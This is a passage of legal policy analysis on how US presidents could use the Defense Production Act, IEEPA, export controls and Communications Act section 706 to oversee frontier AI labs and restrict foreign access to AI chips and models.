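In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports regular, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal kept the 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ thresholds, and applied to clusters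 only if their networks ran at 300 gigabits per second or more.

Suppose a lab plans to train a model on 50,000 AI chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and the lab achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual speed of the run | 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second |
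| Length of the run | 90 × 86,400 seconds | 7.8 million seconds |
| Total computation | 2 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Maximum speed of the cluster | 50,000 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second |

The lab would have had to report the run, which would pass 10²⁶ operations on its 58th day. A 50-day run on the same chips would have stayed below that threshold. The owner would not have had to report the cluster itself, which has only half the speed that would require a report. But an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers. If officials counted those operations, the cluster would be almost exactly at the speed threshold.

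A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing capacity grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in December 2025. If OpenAI had used all of that capacity, it would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The quarterly rule was still a proposal. Section 705 did not change, so Trump or a later president could send AI companies a new survey without asking Congress.

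### Whether safety tests belong in an industrial survey

Critics object that Biden used a law meant for studying defense industries to supervise AI. The Mercatus Center notes that his order also responded to broader worries, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses. Quarterly reports on unreleased models look more like a bank's filings to its regulator than a one-time survey of how many ships the country's shipyards can build.

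In reply, the government would first cite the 2003 amendment. It would argue that the labs are part of the industrial base because the military uses frontier models, and that officials can't judge what a model adds to national defense without knowing what it can do. Surveys already cover research and technical capabilities. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock 2024) includes the DPA among the most promising existing laws for that purpose.

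The government has the better argument when it asks about computing capacity, the security of weights and a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but a weaker one when it asks about general product safety. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar." A company's lawyer would quote this to show that officials wanted to set a safety standard. Section 705 only lets officials collect information, so they could not have used it to block a model that failed to meet that standard.

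It is also unclear whether the power to inspect "property" would let officials test an unreleased model themselves. They could argue that running a model is the only useful way to inspect it. The lab could reply that the section covers existing information, whereas a test produces new information.

### The unpublished framework of 2026

The Trump administration has instead asked labs to give it access to their models voluntarily. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to design a framework for this within 60 days. Developers can ask whether a model they are building is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides this, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as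 operators of critical infrastructure.

The order cites the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, but no specific statute. It says nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that a mandatory scheme would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one imposed without it. Without a special statute, a president can still have agencies invite companies to cooperate, but the framework depends on the labs' consent.

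Section 705 makes it a crime to disclose confidential information, but only if officials obtained it under that section. The 2026 order calls for confidentiality protections but creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A lab that shares a model under the framework would therefore have to rely on a separate agreement or trade secret law to protect it.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner also asked whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,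 2026). A small developer may therefore have to ask officials whether rules it has never read apply to its model, while larger competitors can plan for them.

The biggest open question is what happens to a lab that refuses. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner's longer article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other lab, making the framework voluntary "in name only." The center is a liberal advocacy group, but the article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

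An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the export rules cover public access to the models. Commerce seems to have treated that access as an export to the foreigners who might use them, but the department has said that potential access alone does not count. Commerce could have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for them. If the essay is right, the pressure on labs to cooperate comes partly from a power that a court might reject. Even so, a lab ready to launch a model may prefer a 30-day review to months in court.

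Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made further promises in September, when they signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Morally binding" presumably means that the government could not enforce the commitment in court. In *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes the White House as saying that companies will set minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027.

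### How section 708 protects companies that cooperate

When competitors agree on common standards or timetables, they risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, without considering the reasons. Section 708 gives companies a defense if the government initiates and approves their agreement. The U.S. Code requires these steps:

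1. The president finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. He may delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to do so.
3. The official chairs meetings to draft the agreement, with the Justice Department and the FTC taking part. The government must announce each meeting seven days ahead and keep a full transcript. The public may attend unless the subject falls under an exemption, such as the one for classified matters.
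4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publishes that finding.

An agreement lasts five years, and the government can renew it. The attorney general or the responsible official can end it at any time, which removes protection for anything the companies do afterwards. If someone sues, the companies must prove that the agreement covered their actions and that they followed its terms. The government must also have actively supervised the agreement.

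The process is slow. During the pandemic, FEMA, the federal disaster agency, held a public meeting on a voluntary agreement on May 21, 2020, and received 34 comments (FEMA, 2020). William Barr, then attorney general, made his finding on July 31, according to the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). The notices appeared on August 17, almost three months after the meeting. After an event that damages critical infrastructure, the president can personally waive the ten-day consultation, but the attorney general must still make the finding. AI labs that wanted protection in a crisis would therefore need an agreement in place beforehand.

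Trump took the first step for munitions on June 11, 2026. In a memo to Hegseth, he made the required finding, citing "limited production capacity" and "fragile supply chains", and delegated the power to negotiate agreements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said the aim was to let suppliers discuss shared problems and "essentially collude." *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that he had sought this for nine months. The memo covers munitions, so an agreement among AI labs would probably need its own finding.

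### Sharing safety findings, or agreeing to slow down

An agreement to share safety findings would fit section 708 fairly well. Suppose one lab discovers that its model can take over the control systems of power plants, and wants to warn its competitors and compare safeguards. Officials could easily justify an agreement to do this as protecting critical infrastructure, but they would have more trouble justifying one about chatbots' effects on teenagers.

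The labs may not need the protection for much of this work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks courts would probably allow most joint testing and sharing of incident reports, and a 2015 law already exempts sharing information about cybersecurity threats. But uncertainty can deter companies even from lawful cooperation, and Just Security notes that getting advance guidance from the antitrust agencies often takes months. Section 708 would not be faster, but it would give the labs a defense in court, including against private lawsuits.

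Agreeing to slow development is legally riskier. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 staff from several competing labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Anthropic has said it expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat such a pact as a limit on output, which is ordinarily illegal whatever the justification. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

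A lab sued under antitrust law for coordinating with competitors might lose even if it argued that the coordination was for safety. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. A lab that lost could owe three times the plaintiff's damages.

Felstead's 2026 article recommends new guidance or legislation. It does not mention section 708, which could in principle solve the problem without either. Section 708 covers agreements "to help provide for the national defense" and does not explicitly require them to increase production. If officials believed the next generation of models could disable the power grid, they could argue that a six-month pause to strengthen the grid would serve national defense.

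Opponents would point to the section's title, which refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply." They would also attack the attorney general's finding, because a pause restricts competition more than almost any alternative. They could argue, for example, that the labs should share safety findings and each decide whether to pause. The government would have to show that no lab would stop alone, which is plausible because a lab that did would lose ground to its competitors. A short pause with a clear trigger, such as a failed test for dangerous cyber abilities, would have a reasonable chance in court, but an indefinite pause would probably fail.

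Even a valid agreement would bind only the labs that joined, so Chinese labs could keep training. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would have to include labs in several countries. The agreement would also protect its members only from federal antitrust law and similar state laws, so European regulators could still object.

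## Blocking transactions and assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 50 U.S.C. 1701-1708, is the broadest emergency power a president could use to try to slow Chinese AI labs by cutting them off from American chips, cloud services and investment. It can also affect American companies, because nearly every large AI company has foreign customers and investors.

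### The conditions for using it

To use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes "in whole or substantial part" from abroad. His order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

Courts rarely question whether a threat is unusual enough, and in the 2026 tariff case the government argued that courts have no power to review the emergency declaration. The requirement that the threat have a foreign source limits the president more, because it rules out purely domestic attacks. But if thieves in another country stole an American lab's model and used it against American hospitals, the threat would probably qualify even though the model was American.

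The president may use IEEPA only to "deal with" the threat he declared, and a new threat requires a new declaration. In 2025 the Court of International Trade, a specialized federal court, ruled that Donald Trump's tariffs over drug trafficking failed this test because they only pressured foreign governments to act against traffickers. The Supreme Court later rejected the tariffs for another reason, so it is still unclear how directly a measure must address the threat. If the president responded to attacks by one country's hackers by banning the rental of chips to any foreigner, a cloud company could argue that most of the ban did not deal with the threat.

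### What an order can do

Section 1702 lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost any dealing in the property, including its use, transfer, import and export. He can therefore cancel existing contracts as well as ban new ones. Since 2001 he has also been able to block property during an investigation.

Blocking freezes property but leaves its ownership unchanged. If a sanctioned Chinese company had accelerators in a Virginia data center, it would still own them, but it could not run them, sell them or collect rent without a license from the Treasury Department. The government could not use them either. The act lets the president confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreign parties he finds were involved. If officials want computing capacity for government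 use, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is a much better tool.

A company that obeys an IEEPA order has a defense against claims that doing so broke its contracts, as it does under the DPA. The penalties for disobeying are much higher than the DPA's. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation to $377,700 by 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Treasury can impose a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. In April 2024 Congress extended the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten.

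Congress also learns more about IEEPA orders than about rated orders. Section 1703 requires the president to consult Congress before acting "in every possible instance", and regularly afterwards. As soon as he acts, he must send Congress a report explaining the circumstances, why they amount to an extraordinary foreign threat, what he will do, why it is necessary and which countries it affects. He must send an update at least every six months. The National Emergencies Act separately requires reports on spending. But section 1703's wording lets the president decide when prior consultation is possible, and IEEPA sets no penalty if he skips it.

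### Technology orders since 2019

In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign technology in American networks. His order lets the Commerce Department prohibit a transaction if a company under a foreign adversary's control supplied the technology and the deal poses an unacceptable risk. Commerce issued its first ban under the order only in June 2024, on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued a broader rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Trump renewed the emergency in May 2026, warning in the White House's *House Document 119-156* (2026) of "potentially catastrophic effects". The order is broad enough that Commerce could probably use it against a Chinese AI service in American products.

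Trump relied on the same emergency in August 2020, when he ordered bans on two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat. Neither ban took effect. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the ban on TikTok downloads hours before it was due to begin. A judge in Pennsylvania ruled for three TikTok creators in October, and Nichols blocked the remaining TikTok restrictions in December.

Each judge relied on one or both of two exemptions in IEEPA. These bar the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", any personal communication that transfers nothing of value, or the import or export of information and informational materials. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not users' videos. Nichols found that the ban would still regulate the videos indirectly.

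Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban for a different reason. She found that it raised serious First Amendment questions, since many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. Joe Biden revoked both orders in June 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Restricting TikTok took a law written for the purpose because the president could not do it under a general emergency statute.

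On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. Commerce proposed a rule three years later. It would also require the companies to report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, as Biden's 2023 AI order had directed. Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office. A president can issue an IEEPA order quickly, but one that needs regulations may take years to affect anyone.

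In August 2023, President Biden ordered Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. The rules took effect in January 2025. They ban investment in a Chinese company developing an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify Treasury if the system falls below those thresholds but was trained with more than 10²³ operations. The rules also cover some systems intended for military, surveillance or hacking uses, regardless of the amount of computation.

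Suppose a Chinese startup trains a model for 60 days on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, but achieves only 40% of that speed in practice.

| Chips | Total computation | Treatment of an American investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations | The investor must notify Treasury |
| 5,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations | Banned |

These are small clusters by the standards of frontier labs, so the ban covers many companies well behind the frontier. The program need not depend on a declared emergency indefinitely, because Congress gave it its own statute in December 2025.

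The newest technology order, which Trump signed in August 2026, restricts the purchase, import and installation of certain foreign-made grid equipment, as Hess (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency over foreign grid equipment, likely eyeing Chinese power hardware*. Trump used IEEPA for this order six months after the Supreme Court had limited the law, but the ruling did not affect its use for bans.

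### The tariff ruling

The issue in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* was whether the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property lets a president impose tariffs. Trump had declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. He then put a 25% duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. The total on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and 12 states sued and won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided the case (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

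On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "regulate" usually means to control by rules, and that the government could not name any statute in which the word included a power to tax. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading, but the government conceded that the agency cannot tax it. The same clause of IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

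The government replied that if a president may ban imports altogether, he may also take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises money for the Treasury. He also gave little weight to a 1975 appeals court decision that had allowed Richard Nixon's import surcharge under IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act.

All six justices in the majority joined that reading of the text. Three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. They stressed that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years, and that the government valued trade deals based on the tariffs at up to $15 trillion. Barrett regards the doctrine as part of ordinary interpretation, while Gorsuch sees it as a safeguard for the separation of powers. Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Clarence Thomas and Samuel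 Alito, arguing among other things that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. Thomas also wrote separately that Congress may hand most of its powers, including the tariff power, to the president.

The Court declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the holding as being about peacetime tariffs. Ordinary sanctions, such as a ban on renting chips to a Chinese lab, still appear lawful, since Chief Justice Roberts cited a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone as a typical use of IEEPA.

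Charging for access would be much riskier. If the president allowed the rentals but required cloud companies to pay the government 15% of the revenue, he could argue that the payment was a license fee, since IEEPA lets him act through "licenses". The Supreme Court allowed fees on oil imports under a different trade law in 1976, but Roberts distinguished that law because it lets the president take whatever action he "deems necessary". A charge that raises revenue from foreign sales would look a lot like the tax the Court had just rejected.

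A president might also rely on the word "regulate" to require a license for every frontier model that has foreign users. This would regulate the "use" of property, as the text allows, and no money would go to the Treasury. But no president has claimed such a power, and it would put a whole domestic industry under his control. The justices might also divide differently. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have applied the major questions doctrine to domestic programs, and they may not see a licensing system for American labs as foreign affairs. Gorsuch pointed out that Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor have often read broad statutes generously. The government would probably lose, but it is hard to predict which justices would vote against it.

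The verbs "direct" and "compel" are another possible basis for orders to American companies. Roberts described the nine verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description covers an order for a cloud company to close a Chinese customer's account, but not an order for it to give the Navy its spare capacity.

### Whether a foreign shareholder is enough

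In a hypothetical case, an American lab owns its model weights and 50,000 accelerators. A Chinese investor owns 4% of the lab's shares, and a Chinese robotics company pays the lab $20 million a year for access to its models. The president declares an emergency over Chinese cyberattacks and sanctions both the investor and the robotics company.

| Property | Foreign interest | Could the president block it? |
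|---|---|---|
| The customer's contract | The Chinese customer is a party to it | Yes |
| The investor's shares | The Chinese investor owns them | Yes. The investor could not sell them without a license. |
| The lab's weights and chips | Only an indirect one, through the 4% stake | Doubtful |

If the lab kept serving the customer for a year, it could face a civil penalty of $40 million, twice the value of the contract. The lab could avoid the penalty by closing the customer's account. If the 4% stake made all the lab's property blockable, the president could shut the lab down.

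The government's best argument comes from Treasury's sanctions rules, which define an interest in property as an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect." Someone who owns 4% of a company benefits indirectly from everything the company owns. The 2019 technology order also counts a foreigner's interest in a contract for a service, so presidents have long read the phrase broadly.

After the September 11 attacks, appeals courts accepted a broad reading of the Act in two cases about American charities. In 2002 the Seventh Circuit allowed Treasury to freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois corporation. The court looked at who benefited from the property and reasoned that a charity that sends aid abroad holds its money for foreigners. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit upheld the blocking of the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that the government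 accused of funding Hamas. It rejected the charity's argument that the government could block the money only if Hamas had a legally enforceable claim to it.

Incorporating in the United States therefore does not by itself protect a company. But both charities allegedly existed to move money to people abroad, while a lab uses its chips for its own business. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), a case about a different statute, that owning shares in a company does not by itself mean owning its assets. Treasury similarly treats a company as automatically blocked only when sanctioned owners together hold at least 50% of it, although the government could describe that threshold as an enforcement choice rather than a limit on its power under the statute.

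A passive minority stake held by a foreigner should not be enough to let the president block an AI lab's chips or model weights. Foreigners own shares in almost every large American company. If any stake were enough, the law's requirement of a foreign interest would exclude very little, and the president could control most of the economy by declaring an emergency. After the tariff ruling, a court would want much clearer language from Congress before accepting a power that broad.

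A lab's contracts put it at greater risk of blocking than its foreign shareholders do. If it licensed a foreign cloud company to host a copy of its model, that company would have a direct interest in the copy, and possibly in the weights more generally. A foreign lender that accepted the weights as collateral would have an even clearer interest. The lab could buy out some of these interests, but it would have to do so before the property was blocked, because buying blocked property requires a government license.

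A freeze authorized by the statute must still comply with the Constitution. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Treasury needed a warrant to freeze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon. A federal judge in Ohio reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about a freeze imposed during an investigation. Those rulings do not bind courts elsewhere, but an American AI lab could use them to challenge a freeze on constitutional grounds that would not be available to a company in Beijing.

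### Whether model weights are informational material

If model weights count as informational material, the president cannot use IEEPA to stop anyone from importing or exporting them, however serious the threat. This limit would apply to an American lab sending weights abroad and to an American startup downloading a Chinese model.

The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, artworks, news feeds and CD-ROMs. A lawyer for the startup would say that a weights file is information in digital form, which is what Congress meant to protect when it broadened the wording in 1994. The government would reply that all the examples except CD-ROMs are things people read, watch or listen to, while weights are useful only as part of a working program. Treasury's Iran rules support the government's reading, since they do not let companies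 use the exemption to export software subject to Commerce's export rules.

Those export rules generally do not cover published software, so there is a reasonable argument that the exemption applies to a model anyone can download. The argument is weak for weights that a lab keeps secret. No court appears to have decided either question.

A second argument may protect published weights from being blocked. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that Treasury could not use IEEPA to block parts of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency, because those parts were code that no one could own, change or control. A developer likewise cannot take back a model once thousands of people have copied it. But the developer may still claim copyright and set license terms, so a court might not apply the ruling to weights.

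The exemption also has an exception for exports "otherwise controlled" under a 1979 export law. Congress has since repealed most of that law, though the government would argue that its replacement serves the same purpose. The Biden-era rule that Commerce abandoned in May 2025 would have helped the government by requiring an export license for certain weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered only closed weights, meaning those the developer had not published. Commerce did not formally remove the export-control category for weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without that category, the government has a weaker argument that weights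 fall outside the exemption.

Winning this point would not protect a lab's whole business, because most customers pay for access to a model and never receive its weights. The lab could argue that the model's answers are informational too, and that cutting off access would regulate them indirectly, as the TikTok ban did with videos. But Treasury's rules don't exempt material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot produces its answers only after the customer asks a question.

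### Export controls that need no emergency

The restrictions that most affect AI chips rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not IEEPA. The act gives Commerce standing power to require licenses for sending goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites it as the authority for the January rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Commerce now considers each license application individually instead of normally refusing it. An exporter may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it has sold for use in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips first.

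Commerce could make that change without declaring an emergency or asking for public comments. The regulations still list IEEPA among their legal authorities, partly because presidents used emergency orders to keep the controls in force from 2001, when the older export law lapsed, until 2018. But the chip controls would remain in force even if every national emergency ended.

Export controls are harder to apply to cloud computing, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without anyone shipping it to China. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that the controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access. The House has passed his bill to extend them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule without waiting for the bill. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips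 to a data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that operators may have to count linked data centers together, and that centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

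The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips that have never left the United States. IEEPA could cover those rentals, because a rental contract with a Chinese customer is property in which a foreigner has an interest. The president would need an emergency that covers the threat, but he would not need to show that anything had crossed a border.

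## Closing or taking control of communications facilities under Section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, lets the president close a communications facility or put a government department in charge of it, even if no foreigner has an interest in the property. On paper, that makes it a stronger tool than IEEPA against an American AI company. But the section covers only communications, and Congress wrote it for radio, telephones and telegraphs.

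### What each subsection allows

Section 706, as codified in the U.S. Code, contains three main powers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the communications industry, issues the relevant rules.

| | Priority, subsection (a) | Radio, subsection (c) | Wire, subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war in which the United States is engaged | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States |
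| What the president may do | Make carriers send essential defense communications first | Suspend or amend FCC rules, close stations, remove their equipment, or let a department use or control them | The same, for wire facilities |
| Compensation | None | For use or control | For use or control |
| Time limit | The end of the war | None stated | Six months after the war or threat ends, or an earlier date that Congress sets by concurrent resolution |

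The priority power in subsection (a) applies only to carriers, which the U.S. Code defines as companies "engaged as a common carrier for hire" in communications. A cloud provider that rents out accelerators is not a carrier, so the president can't use this power to get computing time. Subsection (b) lets him use the armed forces in wartime to stop people from forcibly obstructing communications. It would allow soldiers to guard a cable station against saboteurs, but not to seize the station from its owner.

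The power over radio is much easier to trigger than the power over wire communications. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the FCC, pointed out this difference in a speech covered by Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. A hurricane could justify closing a mobile network but not a telephone exchange. For an AI company, the radio power mostly threatens the connection to its customers. SpaceX's satellite internet service depends on radio stations that a president could close in a national emergency, but its AI clusters do not.

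The clause on devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles does not give the government a way around this. An accelerator runs at roughly 2,000 megacycles, well within that range, but the president may close such a device only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles," and no server is. Congress added those words in 1951 to keep enemies from navigating by American signals.

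When the government uses or controls a facility, the president decides what compensation is fair and certifies the amount to Congress, which must appropriate the money. An owner who rejects the amount gets 75% of it and can sue for more. Suppose the Navy runs a cable station for six months and the president certifies $40 million, but the owner thinks $60 million is fair. The owner would receive $30 million and sue. The court would award another $30 million if it agreed with the owner, or $10 million if it agreed with the president.

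The compensation clause does not mention closure. If officials shut a facility without using it, the owner would have to rely on the Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation.

Under Section 706, a company that willfully disobeys an order can be fined up to $5,000, half the DPA's maximum. An individual can get a $1,000 fine and a year in prison, or up to 20 years if the aim was to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The fines would hardly deter a cloud company, but the government would not have to rely on them, because the president can have the equipment removed or put his own officials in charge.

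### From radio to wire

Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, traces the radio power to the Radio Act of 1912, which Woodrow Wilson used during the First World War to put radio stations under the Navy. Wilson needed a new law to take over telephones and telegraphs, and Congress passed one in July 1918. Six days later he proclaimed that the government would take control of every telephone and telegraph system in the country at the end of the month. The Postmaster General was in charge, but the companies' managers and staff continued to operate the systems.

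That law lapsed after the war, and the 1934 Act gave the president closure and takeover powers over radio alone. In June 1941 Charles Fahy, the assistant solicitor general, confirmed in the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941) that these powers did not cover cables. He believed Franklin Roosevelt could censor undersea cables anyway, as commander in chief, but recommended legislation "to put the matter beyond doubt."

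Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended extending the president's powers over radio to wire communications in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941). The committee reasoned that the military might need a line immediately, and that the country had several thousand independent telephone companies, too many to negotiate with in a crisis. Messages also passed between radio and wire on the same route, so control of one was of little use without the other. The committee stressed that no agency planned to take over communications in general, but it wanted the president to be able to act "in particular instances."

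The extension became law in January 1942, and Roosevelt (1942) used it that March in *Executive Order 9089*. The order authorized the Defense Communications Board, made up of officials from the FCC, the military and other departments, to choose wire facilities for government use, control, inspection or closure. The board was to act only where essential to the war and to disrupt industry as little as possible. Those limits came from the order, not the statute, so another president could leave them out.

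The board, later renamed the Board of War Communications, "directed the closing of stations and facilities" and set priorities for defense messages, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Board of War Communications*. That summary doesn't give a separate figure for wire facilities, but the actions on radio are easier to identify. The FCC suspended normal amateur radio the day after Pearl Harbor, according to QST's *War Comes* (1942), and an order printed in the Heinl Report (1942) directed the Navy to take over coastal and marine relay stations.

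Harry Truman abolished the board in February 1947. No public record shows a president closing or taking over a wire facility under section 706 since then. The government has instead used the section to prepare for emergencies, including in Cold War plans in case of a nuclear attack and in the secret orders that presidents keep ready to sign. Under a 2012 executive order, the director of the White House science office would exercise most of the section's powers after the president issued the necessary proclamation.

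*No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a JURIST commentary by the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, goes too far in claiming that no president has invoked these powers since 1934. Roosevelt's order cites the wire clause by number. But nobody has tested that clause on a network more modern than those of the 1940s.

### Whether a data center is a "facility for wire communication"

The wire power covers any "facility or station for wire communication". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994) describes wire communication as the "transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, between the points of origin and reception. The definition includes all facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", such as the receipt, forwarding and delivery of messages. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) uses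 the same wording.

The argument over whether Section 706 covers AI is mostly about the word "incidental". A telephone exchange's equipment is incidental to transmission because it exists to connect calls. In a data center, transmission is usually incidental to computing, because the cables are there to serve the computers.

A fiber landing station is the building where an undersea cable comes ashore, and Section 706 plainly covers it. The House committee wrote that "wire" includes cables, and Wilson had taken over undersea cables. Although fiber carries light instead of electric current, it is at least an "other like connection".

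A cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud provider runs in one area. Some of its equipment stores and forwards email or routes traffic between networks, which is very close to the statute's examples. Other equipment runs payroll software or trains models. The government would argue that the "facility" is the whole building, so one room of routers is enough to put everything else in it under the president's control. It could add that Congress did not limit the power to telephone companies. The House committee noted that firms "engaged in other businesses" owned thousands of miles of wire, and it wanted the president's power to cover those lines too.

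The provider could cite the same passage. The committee was concerned with those firms' wires, and nothing in its report suggests that a railroad with a private telegraph line would have had to give up its locomotive factories. Roosevelt's order also let the board select "portions" of a facility. The provider's reading is better, and a court would probably let the government close or run a region's networking equipment but not its accelerators, though the result could differ in a building where the two are hard to separate.

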